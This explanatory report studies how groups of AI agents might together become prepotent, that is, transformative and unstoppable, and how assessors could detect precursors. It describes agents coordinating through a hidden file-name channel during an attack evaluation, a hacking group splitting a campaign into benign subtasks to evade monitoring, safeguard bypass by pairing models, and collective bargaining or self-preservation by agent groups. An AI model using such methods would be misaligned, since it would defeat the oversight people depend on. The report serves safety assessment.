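# Collective capabilities of AI systems and the early detection of prepotence

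## What prepotence is and how a group of AI systems could have it

An AI technology is prepotent if its use could change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could then stop or reverse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a survey of how AI research might raise or lower the risk of human extinction, gave the word this technical sense. In ordinary English, "prepotent" means very powerful. Prepotence is still hypothetical, but it should be studied in advance because people who discover it late can, by definition, no longer stop it.

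Prepotence is easiest to imagine in a single very capable system, and Critch and Krueger noted that most technical safety research up to 2020 had dealt with one AI system serving one person. But a large number of systems, perhaps from different firms and for different purposes, could also have a power together that none of them has alone. For example, they might be able to extract concessions from a company or a government. Ordinary product tests don't cover such a group, because nobody releases it as a product.

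### Agents, instances and swarms

In this report, an agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a browser. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and plans again.

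An instance is one running copy of a model. A firm can run thousands of instances with the same trained parameters, and they can still work against each other. *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the example of two copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, one instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. It is hard to predict whether the two would cooperate or compete. So an assessor can't tell whether instances will act as a team just from knowing that they share parameters or have different instructions.

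A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. Agents can affect one another through messages or, as Reid and colleagues note, through a file system that several of them read and write. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that agents rarely coordinated deliberately outside coding tools, which start worker agents for parts of a job. But agents serving different employees could already affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code.

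A swarm is a large multi-agent system that coordinates with little or no central direction. The word comes from research on flocks and ant colonies, where, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, many simple agents produce collective behavior at a scale beyond their own reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers disclosed that the company's agents had coordinated through unintended channels while attacking the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents turned file names inside a compromised software repository into a hidden message board and began to call themselves a "swarm". Ants are a poor guide to this swarm, because each of its members could plan, write code and use what the others had posted.

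This report also uses the term "collective capability" for something a group of AI systems can do that no member can do alone under the same conditions. The conditions must be the same because a hundred agents will get more done in an hour than one agent simply by being more numerous.

### What the definition requires

Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether the units or their makers cooperate or compete. A group can therefore meet the definition of prepotence even if it has no common goal and does not amount to a single agent.

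The definition of prepotence has an impact clause and an unstoppability clause. The impact clause requires a technology to transform the Earth at least as significantly as everything humanity has done so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The unstoppability clause requires that no collective of humans living at the time could reverse or stop the transformation, even if all its members suddenly agreed to try. Changing the form of the transformation doesn't count as stopping it.

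Assuming that all of humanity agrees makes the standard very strict. Countries keep emitting carbon because each follows its own incentives, but emissions are not unstoppable in this sense, even if negotiations fail, because humanity could end them if everyone agreed to. A finding of "not prepotent" is therefore only weakly reassuring. Governments that disagree may fail to stop a group of AI systems that they could have stopped within a week by acting together.

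The wording also leaves open whether stopping a system counts as possible when doing so would cause great harm. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that trying to eliminate electricity today would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life. Humanity could literally give up electricity if everyone agreed, but few people would call that an option. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, avoids this ambiguity by counting a scenario as loss of control if regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) then bases its incident response scheme on the difference between the two. Read literally, prepotence covers only the impossible case, but the extremely costly case matters at least as much to an assessor because people can still try to regain control.

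Prepotence overlaps with two better-known ideas, transformative AI and lock-in. Transformative AI, a term from the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy Project, corresponds roughly to the impact clause alone, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop once it is in use. Writers often use "transformative" loosely. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes wide use across many sectors, irreversible change in one domain, and upheaval on the scale of the industrial revolution. It also discusses lock-in, where a society depends so heavily on a path that leaving it becomes extremely difficult, and gives nuclear weapons as an example. Lock-in looks like unstoppability to the people inside it, but where rivalry between people sustains it, they could in principle end it by agreement.

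The term "superintelligence" describes breadth of ability. In 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their benchmark is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They allow that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances.

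Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would probably be unstoppable. Critch and Krueger do not start from this claim, because his arguments seem to them to assume something close to a rational agent, and because a technology could be unstoppable without most of the abilities that superintelligence involves. Genewein and colleagues caution that intelligence far above the human level would still face physical and computational limits and would not be omnipotent. An assessor who waits for a group of agents to become better than people at everything is therefore using the wrong criterion for prepotence.

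### Three routes, and how a group might take them

Critch and Krueger name technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen as abilities that might make a technology prepotent. They argue, mostly by analogy, that each is possible in principle, and they give no probabilities.

Technological autonomy means being able to outdo the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals at original research and engineering. A technology that could do this might build something prepotent, or might expand its own physical operations until people could no more contend with them than wild animals can with human industry. Because the human effort is collective, a group of AI systems seems a more natural candidate to match it than a single system. Genewein and colleagues describe how agents could divide a problem among specialists to get around the limits of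 any one model, such as the amount of text it can handle at once. They imagine fully automated corporations as the extreme case.

They also give reasons for doubt. Today's groups often specialize only superficially, by giving one general model different prompts, and their gains often come from working in parallel. They consider it an open research question how much more than this a group of near-identical agents can achieve. Digital researchers running at superhuman speed would also still have to wait for physical experiments to finish and for factories to make better chips.

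On the replication route, a technology copies itself and consumes physical resources too quickly for civilization to intervene. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can destroy an organism by overwhelming or evading its immune system, without being more intelligent than its host in any natural sense. A single system that takes this route becomes a group by copying itself. Genewein and colleagues note that a digital system can be duplicated with its memory intact, moved to other hardware, and halted and resumed, all of which would help it spread. The outcome depends on how much hardware the copies can obtain and how quickly people can cut them off, neither of which can be learned by testing one copy.

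Social acumen is the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. Critch and Krueger give the Holocaust as a historical example and attribute it largely to the influence of one person's words during geopolitical unrest. A group of AI systems could exert such influence through many conversations at once. Genewein and colleagues remark that an AI chief executive or politician might literally be able to talk to every employee or voter.

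A group of AI systems could also gain concessions without being eloquent. Critch and Krueger suggest that some number of cooperating AI systems might turn out to be capable of collective bargaining with states or powerful corporations, and that this could amount to unrecognized prepotence. A trade union has leverage because its members can withhold their work. Agents that ran a company's logistics or maintained its software would have the same kind of leverage if they acted together. How much they had would depend partly on the agents and partly on how far the company had come to rely on them. Bargaining power over one company is far short of prepotence, but the worry is that it could grow into it.

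### Prepotence that arrives after release

Critch and Krueger's definition of a prepotent AI deployment event covers both the release of a technology that is already prepotent and the moment when a technology already in use becomes prepotent. They treat the two alike because humanity's loss of control from then on may be much the same. AI developers usually test a model before they release it, and those tests could miss the second kind of event.

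A technology might become prepotent after release by gaining a new ability. It might also become prepotent without changing, because people grow weaker. Critch and Krueger give the example of a conflict that destroys human resources or coordination, leaving people unable to manage a system they could once have managed. A group of AI systems can also change when users start more instances, firms connect their agents to those of suppliers, or someone gives an agent access to a payment system. Any of these steps can alter what the group can do, though none is a release in the usual sense.

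Unrecognized prepotence is prepotence that the developers fail to notice before the technology is both deployed and prepotent. Sometimes the technology becomes prepotent only after deployment, and the developers fail to foresee this because they have too little information, don't pay attention to the information they have, or misjudge it. In other cases the technology is prepotent from the start and the developers never assessed it properly, perhaps because its behavior concealed some of its abilities. Critch and Krueger consider such cases especially dangerous because any safety work the developers did was based on a mistaken idea of what the technology could do.

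When a group of AI systems becomes prepotent, there may be no developers in a position to notice. Critch and Krueger call development uncoordinated when no single team is primarily responsible for a dangerous technology. In their example, Group A runs a powerful system that manages machine-learning development online. The system lacks a key cognitive ability, so it isn't prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to acquire the missing ability, and becomes prepotent.

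Each group could have assessed its own product honestly and found it harmless. Some members might have seen the danger and continued because their local incentives favored it. Because the "key cognitive ability" is unspecified, the example illustrates a kind of accident but can't be used to estimate how probable one is. Critch and Krueger call the build-up of such combinable parts "AI pollution", and they want assessments of public algorithms and hardware to consider what the parts could produce together. They put a self-sustaining economy of autonomous corporations in the same category.

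Reid and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from much more ordinary failures. They argue that failures in multi-agent systems can't be broken down into failures of individual agents, so governance has to address the interacting system. In practice, unrecognized prepotence and uncoordinated development would tend to occur together, because people are unlikely to watch for an outcome that nobody is responsible for.

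Critch and Krueger also warn that an unexpected coalition of AI systems could bring about a runaway loss of power for humanity, though they say little about how one would form. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) raises a related possibility, that several simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with capabilities and goals distinct from those of any member. Critch and Krueger also consider a coalition that everyone expected but that human institutions failed to work together to stop. In a 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, Critch said he thought existential risk was most likely to come from the side effects of competition among multiple AIs and their stakeholders, a problem that industry has no natural incentive to deal with.

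### Prepotence and misalignment

Prepotence doesn't determine whether a technology would be good or bad for people. AI alignment is the problem of getting a system to behave well according to the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species can't survive. By that standard, a technology could be both prepotent and aligned. A chatbot that threatens its users is misaligned in the everyday sense but far from prepotent.

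Critch and Krueger think prepotence tends to lead to disaster by default. People need a narrow range of temperature, air pressure, oxygen, water and food, while machines can work under the ocean or on Mars. Most possible future states of the Earth fall outside the range people can survive in, so an unstoppable transformation that nobody had tried to make safe would probably end in one of them. How convincing this argument is depends on how one imagines the technology coming about. Critch and Krueger compare an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, but developers don't pick systems at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated care would lower the risk by some unknown amount. The comparison fits better for a group of systems that arises by accident, because nobody has taken care to make the group as a whole safe.

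The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the capabilities that would let AI systems undermine human control from the propensity to use them and from a deployment environment that provides the opportunity. Assessing prepotence mainly involves examining capabilities and environment. This makes groups easier to assess, because thousands of agents may serve thousands of users, and there may be no answer to what the group as a whole is trying to do.

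### Looking for precursors

An assessor can't wait for prepotence to occur before reporting it, because once the unstoppability clause holds, a correct finding comes too late to prevent the change, although people might still be able to channel it. Nobody can run the decisive experiment either, since it would require deploying the technology and getting all of humanity to try to stop it. Evidence of a technology's effects is also scarce while it is new and easy to withdraw, and firms and governments may depend on it by the time those effects are clear.

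Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ is the consequential capabilities of AI systems, and $C_{\text{control}}$ is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap widens whenever AI capability grows faster than control. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge, so the formula gives neither a numerical value nor a safety threshold. Knowing that the gap is widening does not show whether it is safe, since even a constant gap may already be unsafe.

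The formula is useful because it includes both terms. A group of agents can come closer to prepotence without gaining any ability if the people around it lose the skills or substitutes they would need to do without it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that control can become inadequate even if no AI surpasses people in every domain. More limited systems may be enough if firms deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

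So the assessor looks for precursors, which are observable abilities and circumstances that would probably be in place before prepotence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several abilities relevant to loss of control, including autonomous planning, deception, evasion of oversight, persuasion, and the creation or maintenance of copies. That list covers what an AI system can do, but for a group, the assessor also needs to know how the agents affect one another, what they control together, and how quickly people could replace them.

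Evidence of this kind is always indirect. A group of agents could show any one precursor and never come near prepotence. Getting from "these agents can do this together" to "people may soon be unable to stop them" requires a further argument, which others can dispute. The signs that would most easily settle that dispute, such as a government already giving way to a group of agents, would also appear last.

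## Arguments for and against abilities that only the group has

People who call a group of agents more capable than its members may mean one of three things. The group may do more of the same work, just as a hundred translators produce more pages than one. It may finish a job in time when a single agent would finish too late. Or it may do something that no member could do alone, even with unlimited time.

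### More work, faster work and new abilities

Many systems doing the same simple task can be dangerous even if the group gains no new ability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many weak computers flood a target with traffic. Each computer does something easy, but together they defeat defenses that assume a single attacker with limited bandwidth.

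Speed depends on how much of a job agents can do at the same time. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, apply Amdahl's law, a formula from parallel computing, to teams of language models. If a fraction $p$ of the work can be divided among $N$ agents, the greatest possible speed-up is

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours, and 5 of those hours are steps that must be done in sequence. A hundred agents can split the other 95 hours, so they finish in 5.95 hours, a speed-up of about 17. A thousand agents would still need about 5.1 hours. No number of agents could finish in less than 5 hours, so the speed-up cannot exceed 20. If half of the job were sequential, the limit would be 2.

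Real teams tend to fall short of this limit. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that coding teams of up to five agents generally did so even when most of the subtasks were independent. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this with an efficiency factor, because agents coordinate in natural language, which is less precise than the protocols that connect processors.

Even so, a 17-fold speed-up turns three months of work into less than a week. That could be decisive if the people defending a computer system need a month to repair a flaw. The law also applies only to a job of fixed size, so it doesn't limit the total work done by a group that can always find more targets or customers.

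Whether a group can do something a single agent can't depends on what limits that agent. With unlimited time and a perfect memory, one agent could play every role in turn, and copies of it would add nothing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves the related result that a center that sees every agent's output can do at least as well as one that sees only what a hierarchy passes up to it. Hierarchies are useful only when it is impossible or impractical to bring all the outputs together.

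In practice, some limit usually keeps a single agent from doing everything a group can do. Every model has a context window, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. An agent may have permission to open only some files. Some acts, such as a strike, require many parties to act together. So anyone who claims that only the group has an ability should be able to name the limit that prevents a single agent from having it.

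### How a group could exceed its members

Parallel search is the simplest mechanism. If each of $N$ independent agents solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is $1-(1-p)^N$. With 100 agents and a 2% chance each, the group has about an 87% chance of finding a solution.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that this formula assumes an ideal verifier, meaning the group recognizes the right answer once a member has found it. On average only two of the 100 agents would be right, and in a vote they would lose to any wrong answer that three others shared. In their own tests, voting captured almost none of the potential gain. Some tasks, however, have a built-in check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a stolen password opens the account. Parallel search is therefore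 well suited to breaking into systems, where one success is enough and easy to recognize, but badly suited to matters of judgment.

It is also mainly a gain in speed. One agent that made 100 independent attempts in a row would have the same 87% chance.

Specialization looks more likely to produce new abilities. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes four agents preparing a financial analysis. A coordinator asks one agent to search for market news and company filings. Another extracts the revenue and income figures, and a third runs code to find trends. The coordinator then writes up the results. None of the four could have produced the analysis alone, but only because each lacks some of the tools. A general agent with search, document reading and code execution could probably do the whole job.

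The example still matters because organizations often give agents different tools and permissions on purpose. If the agents can ask one another for help, splitting access between them doesn't limit what they can achieve together. Safeguards on individual models can be bypassed in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues describe how an attacker can combine a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that doesn't, by giving each one the parts of a task that it will do.

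Agents can also pool information that none of them holds alone. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026) models specialists that see local information and each send a coordinator one of a limited number of reports. A specialist with $b$ possible reports conveys at most $\log_2 b$ bits, and the coordinator can't tell apart any two local situations that lead to the same report. For example, if a warehouse agent can report only "enough stock" or "too little", the coordinator can plan for a standard order, but it has to go back and ask if it then receives an order for three times the usual quantity. So a group can make a plan that no specialist could have made and still lose details that one of them knew.

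Pooling information can also defeat security rules. Hammond and colleagues mention inference attacks, in which several parties with limited access each gather a few facts and together infer something sensitive. Each party is limited by its permissions, so more time would not help any of them do this alone.

Mutual checking can make a group more reliable than its members. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, offer a simple mathematical model. An agent fails at a step with probability $e$, a checker catches a share $q$ of the failures, and the agent then tries once more. If the second attempt is as good as the first, the chance that the step still goes wrong is

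$$e(1-q) + qe^2$$

With $e$ at 5% and $q$ at 90%, the failure rate is 0.7%. The calculation assumes that the checker never spoils correct work and can see mistakes that the agent can't. If half of the agent's mistakes have a cause that also keeps the checker from seeing them, $q$ drops to 45% and the failure rate rises to 2.9%.

Groups may also be able to continue work that is too long for one agent's memory. Models often make more mistakes as their input grows, even when all of it fits in the context window. Anchan and Sen call this the attention tax. An agent can avoid it by passing a summary to a new agent, which continues the work.

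*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed more than a million steps of Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without an error. The paper explains that a system that errs on 1% of its steps can expect to fail after about 100 of them. To avoid this, the system split the task into the smallest possible steps, took a vote among several model calls on each step, and flagged suspect answers to reduce errors that the calls might share. Voting works well when errors are rare and independent. A majority vote of three would then cut a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, and larger votes would cut it further.

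Towers of Hanoi has a known rule for breaking it into near-identical steps, and few real projects have such a rule. Anchan and Sen also observe that an agent which clears its own context and restarts from notes gets much the same benefit, so a second agent is not essential. The ability comes from how the work is organized, and a single agent might learn to work that way.

### Emergent agency and the patchwork hypothesis

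Hammond and colleagues also argue that a group might become something like an agent in its own right. They call a behavior emergent if a complex entity shows it but none of its parts does individually. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, which no single termite can do. They distinguish emergence from mere accumulation, and define "emergent agency" as the combination of emergent capabilities and emergent goals.

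Hammond and colleagues' main example of an emergent capability comes from chemistry. One system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third synthesizes chemicals. Connected, they could test and revise their own designs until they produced dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could design alone. Hammond and colleagues compare this to a training method called actor-critic, which combines one part that chooses actions without looking ahead with another that only evaluates. Together, the two can learn to plan for the long term. So even if each component seemed safe because it was narrow or shortsighted, the combination may not be.

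They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in attributing a goal to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behavior. For example, each moderation bot on a social network might only promote engaging posts or filter out unpopular ones. Together, the bots might shift users' political views so consistently that an observer could best predict their behavior by treating the shift as the group's goal. Similarly, agents that came to rely on one another might act to preserve the group, even if none of them would try to preserve itself when working alone.

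Hammond and colleagues admit that this is speculative. In February 2025 they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, and the nearest demonstration they cited used simple construction robots inspired by termites. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through file names, is a closer case, but their coordination doesn't establish that they achieved anything one of them could not have. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) make the more modest claim that aligning agents one at a time does not make the group's behavior predictable, which could be true even of a group with no new abilities.

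Tomašev and colleagues apply similar reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that this ability may first appear in a network of narrower agents that pass tasks to one another. They cite as a precursor Eric Drexler's 2019 model of "Comprehensive AI Services", in which superintelligent capabilities arise from the coordination of many limited services.

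One argument for abilities that only the group has begins with the unevenness of current models, which can reason at doctoral level on some hard problems but make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. The best model is also too expensive for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper specialists, and software that sends each job to the right specialist becomes valuable. Common protocols then let agents find and use one another's skills. Eventually, in this account, the network can do things that no single member can, in enough fields to count as general.

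The change might be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator, an agent that divides up tasks and assigns them. Tomašev and colleagues worry that people might not recognize the change immediately. They expect its pace to depend on the cost of connecting agents. The network will stay sparse while connections are expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, its complexity could grow faster than the safety measures around it. The patchwork might even include people, if agents that set the overall objectives hire them for physical jobs or narrow expertise.

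Part of this case is already dated. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models failed at software tasks that take a person more than three hours. The best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The more a single model can do, the less likely a patchwork of models is to reach generality first. The argument from price is less affected, because a model that can do everything may still be too expensive to use for everything.

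Tomašev and colleagues also expect groups of AI agents to coordinate better than human organizations, partly because one coordinating agent could in principle deal with every participant directly. However, *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* points out that the context window limits how many reports any one agent can take in.

### Objections and replies

Perhaps a group is only a way of spending more on computing. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give this objection a mathematical form. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything available to a single agent, and $M$ the messages that a group would produce from $C$. Then

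$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reasoning is simple. An agent that holds $C$ could write the messages itself and then do whatever the group would have done with them, so at its best it can't do worse. When Tran and Kiela gave both sides the same number of thinking tokens, the single agent generally matched or beat the groups on questions that require several linked facts.

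The proof assumes that the single agent has all the information and uses it perfectly. An agent without permission to read a file doesn't have all of $C$. Tran and Kiela expect the single agent's advantage to shrink when a long or noisy context degrades its reasoning. *PACE* (2026) lists other exceptions, including tasks that require separate contexts or external tools running in parallel.

For an assessor, a group is no less dangerous because its advantage comes only from more computing, though that is a good objection to claims about teamwork. An attacker who can afford a thousand agents has gained an ability, whether or not one agent with the same budget could have matched them. One agent also can't always make use of that budget, because thinking for longer eventually stops helping. Anchan and Sen show that many short attempts, decided by a vote, will overtake one long attempt if the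 failures the short attempts share are rarer than the errors the long attempt would still make after unlimited thinking.

Coordination has costs as well. Agents working at the same time may overwrite one another's files or wait for the slowest member, as Mieczkowski and colleagues note, and agents working in sequence lose information whenever one summarizes its work for the next. Anchan and Sen calculate when this is worth it, using the example of an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of transactions. An agent that keeps its whole history in context fails on about 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Handing over after every transaction beats using one agent when the number of transactions $L$ satisfies

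$$L > \frac{2(h + \lambda s)}{\lambda k}$$

Here $h$ is the loss at each handoff, $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors rise with each token of context, $s$ is the length of the summary, and $k$ is the number of tokens that each transaction adds. With $h = 0.02$ (roughly a 2% chance of failure), $\lambda = 0.000005$, $s = 300$ and $k = 400$, the right-hand side is 21.5. A single agent therefore does better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of agents does better on longer ones. The chain improves further if it hands off every four or five transactions, because it incurs the handoff loss less often. If accuracy didn't fall as the context grew, a single agent would always do better.

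Anchan and Sen chose these numbers for illustration. They also measured both kinds of error for one real model on a similar ledger task. The formula assumes that errors rise in a straight line, but the measured errors did not, so they worked from the measured curve instead. That curve implied that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. The chain did better at 20, 50 and 100, but Anchan and Sen ran no ledger short enough to test the prediction that a single agent does better below 10. As tasks get longer, the benefit of dividing the work therefore seems more likely to outweigh the errors that coordination adds.

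Errors can spread between agents. If an early summary contains a wrong figure, later agents build on it, and Mieczkowski and colleagues warn that agents inclined to agree with one another may reinforce a false conclusion. The million-step puzzle is the best available counterargument, since a vote at every step can stop an error before the next agent builds on it. But votes and checks use extra tokens, and they can't catch a mistake that all the voters make.

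That leads to the objection that copies of one model think alike. The 87% figure for 100 agents assumed that they succeed or fail independently, whereas copies tend to find the same problems easy and the same problems impossible. Survey statisticians meet a similar difficulty when they interview several people from one household. They estimate how many independent respondents a sample is worth by

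$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between any two members. With $r = 0.1$, 100 agents are worth about 9, and 9 independent agents with a 2% chance each have only about a 17% chance of producing a success. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 10.

The 17% is a rough approximation, because *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the formula for the variance of an average, and a search needs only one success. Fortuna and Bertalanič give the exact expression for the chance that at least one of $N$ agents succeeds, $1 - E[(1-p_k)^N]$, where $p_k$ is an agent's chance on problem $k$ and $E$ is the average over problems. The result depends on how the agents come to be correlated. In every row below, each agent succeeds 2% of the time overall.

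| How the 100 agents' results are related | Correlation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0 | 87% |
| On one occasion in ten they all do the same thing; otherwise they are independent | 0.1 | 78% |
| Problems vary smoothly in difficulty (a beta distribution) | 0.1 | 37% |
| About one problem in six is within reach, and each agent solves such a problem 12% of the time | 0.1 | 17% |

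A group with a measured correlation of 0.1 may therefore usually succeed or usually fail. Real correlations can also be much higher. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten repeated ratings by one model were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to about two independent votes, so using different models may help less than hoped.

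Similarity among agents is a handicap mainly when a group needs varied ideas. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one base model may have fewer conflicts, which would make them easier to coordinate. Agents that gain leverage by all stopping work at once don't need varied ideas. If correlation makes 100 problem-solvers worth only about 9 independent ones, the same correlation could make 100 workers more likely to act together.

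### The case that groups of limited agents are safer

Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, agree that a collective can perform tasks that no component can perform alone, but draw the opposite conclusion about safety. They want developers to build AI systems from agents with deliberately restricted abilities, information, tools and budgets.

A single general model combines useful skills such as coding with dangerous ones such as manipulation, and developers struggle to remove the dangerous skills without damaging the useful ones. With a system of specialists, developers can specify what each agent may see and do, test each agent against that narrow description and log the messages between agents. If something goes wrong, investigators have a better chance of tracing the fault to one component. An office assistant, for instance, should not have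 access to private data, untrusted web pages and outside communication together, since instructions on a malicious page could then cause it to send the data out. If the access is split between separate agents, the attack has to get past the boundaries between them.

Tomašev and colleagues reach a similar view despite their worries about a patchwork. They suggest that a multi-agent system may be "a more governable substrate", because people can regulate transactions between agents more easily than the internal reasoning of one opaque model.

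Hyland and colleagues respond to several objections. Interactions between agents may be harder to predict than the behavior of one model, but they think people can inspect messages and logs more easily than a model's internal activity, as long as the agents communicate only through readable channels. Hyland and colleagues also propose separating planning from execution and proposals from approval, because planning and persuasion have both good and bad uses. An orchestrator with unlimited access would bring back the all-powerful single agent, so they suggest several restricted orchestrators that check one another and refer critical decisions to people.

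These are good answers for a system that somebody designs and controls. They are weaker for groups that form by accident, where nobody sets the boundaries. The agents that used file names as a message board, for example, found a channel that nobody had meant them to have. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that today's agent ecosystems are developing around systems that were never designed to be bounded. They also accept that bounding reduces general capability per unit of computing, which gives competing firms a reason to loosen the bounds. Limits on individual agents probably make a group safer when someone controls the connections between them, but they offer much less protection when agents can freely trade what each lacks.

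### Evidence that would decide between the sides

To separate teamwork from spending, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a ratio:

$$\Gamma = \frac{\Phi_M}{\Phi_S}$$

$\Phi_M$ is the group's performance, and $\Phi_S$ is the best that a single agent can achieve with the same total resources. A ratio $\Phi_M/\Phi_S$ above 1 suggests a gain from collaboration. The ratio will overstate this gain unless the single agent can use whatever strategy works best, such as making repeated attempts or clearing its context. If groups reliably scored above 1 against single agents with the same tools and permissions, the objection that their advantage comes only from more computing would fail. If the ratio fell toward 1 as models improved, as some earlier work cited by Tran and Kiela suggests it might, the patchwork hypothesis would look less plausible.

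A group with a low ratio uses its tokens inefficiently, but it could still do great damage if its members together have a budget or a set of permissions that nobody would give to one agent. An assessor also needs to compare the group with the strongest single agent, each as people would really use it and under the same deadline.

For parallel search, the most informative experiment is to run one model many times on each problem and count the problems it never solves. More copies won't help if most failures are on those problems, but if the model eventually solves nearly every problem, a large group would be very capable even though each member usually fails. For long projects, researchers would need to measure how much attention limits and handoffs reduce performance on open-ended work, where the steps are less uniform than entries in a ledger.

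A single success by a hundred agents does not establish an emergent ability, because one of a hundred attempts might succeed by luck. Tomašev and colleagues would look for networks that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. The evidence would be stronger if individual members still failed with more time and the same tools as the group.

Researchers could test the claim that bounded agents are safer by connecting agents that have each passed their own checks and asking hostile testers to make the group do what every member's limits are supposed to prevent. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, to their knowledge, security testing of the most advanced models covered only individual systems. If the limits held while testers added agents, swapped models and opened unmonitored channels, Hyland and colleagues would have a strong case.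 If ordinary agents got around the limits without any help from the testers, developers could no longer certify a group by certifying each agent in it.

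## Deciding which AI agents to assess as one group

An assessor has to decide which agents count as one group before testing them, because the choice can determine the result. Agents that are harmless alone may do harm together, and a test of five agents may miss a problem that appears among fifty.

### How safe members can make an unsafe group

The simplest way to hide a harmful job from monitoring is to divide it into harmless-looking pieces. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group known as GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. According to Anderson, the hackers had Claude break the campaign into subtasks that looked benign, then had other instances of Claude carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognize the campaign once its parts were split among different agents.

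Agents can also change one another's behavior. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) ran groups of 50 agents that all used the same model. Each agent started with one of two opposing opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support.

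One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". With Google's model Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split always moved toward the first opinion. When 90% of the agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed with it, despite the model's leaning toward the first. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, by which they mean any consensus that goes against the group's own leaning, whether or not it is harmful. One of their 100 pairs was cats and dogs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing agents individually can mislead, but weak evidence that groups drift toward harm.

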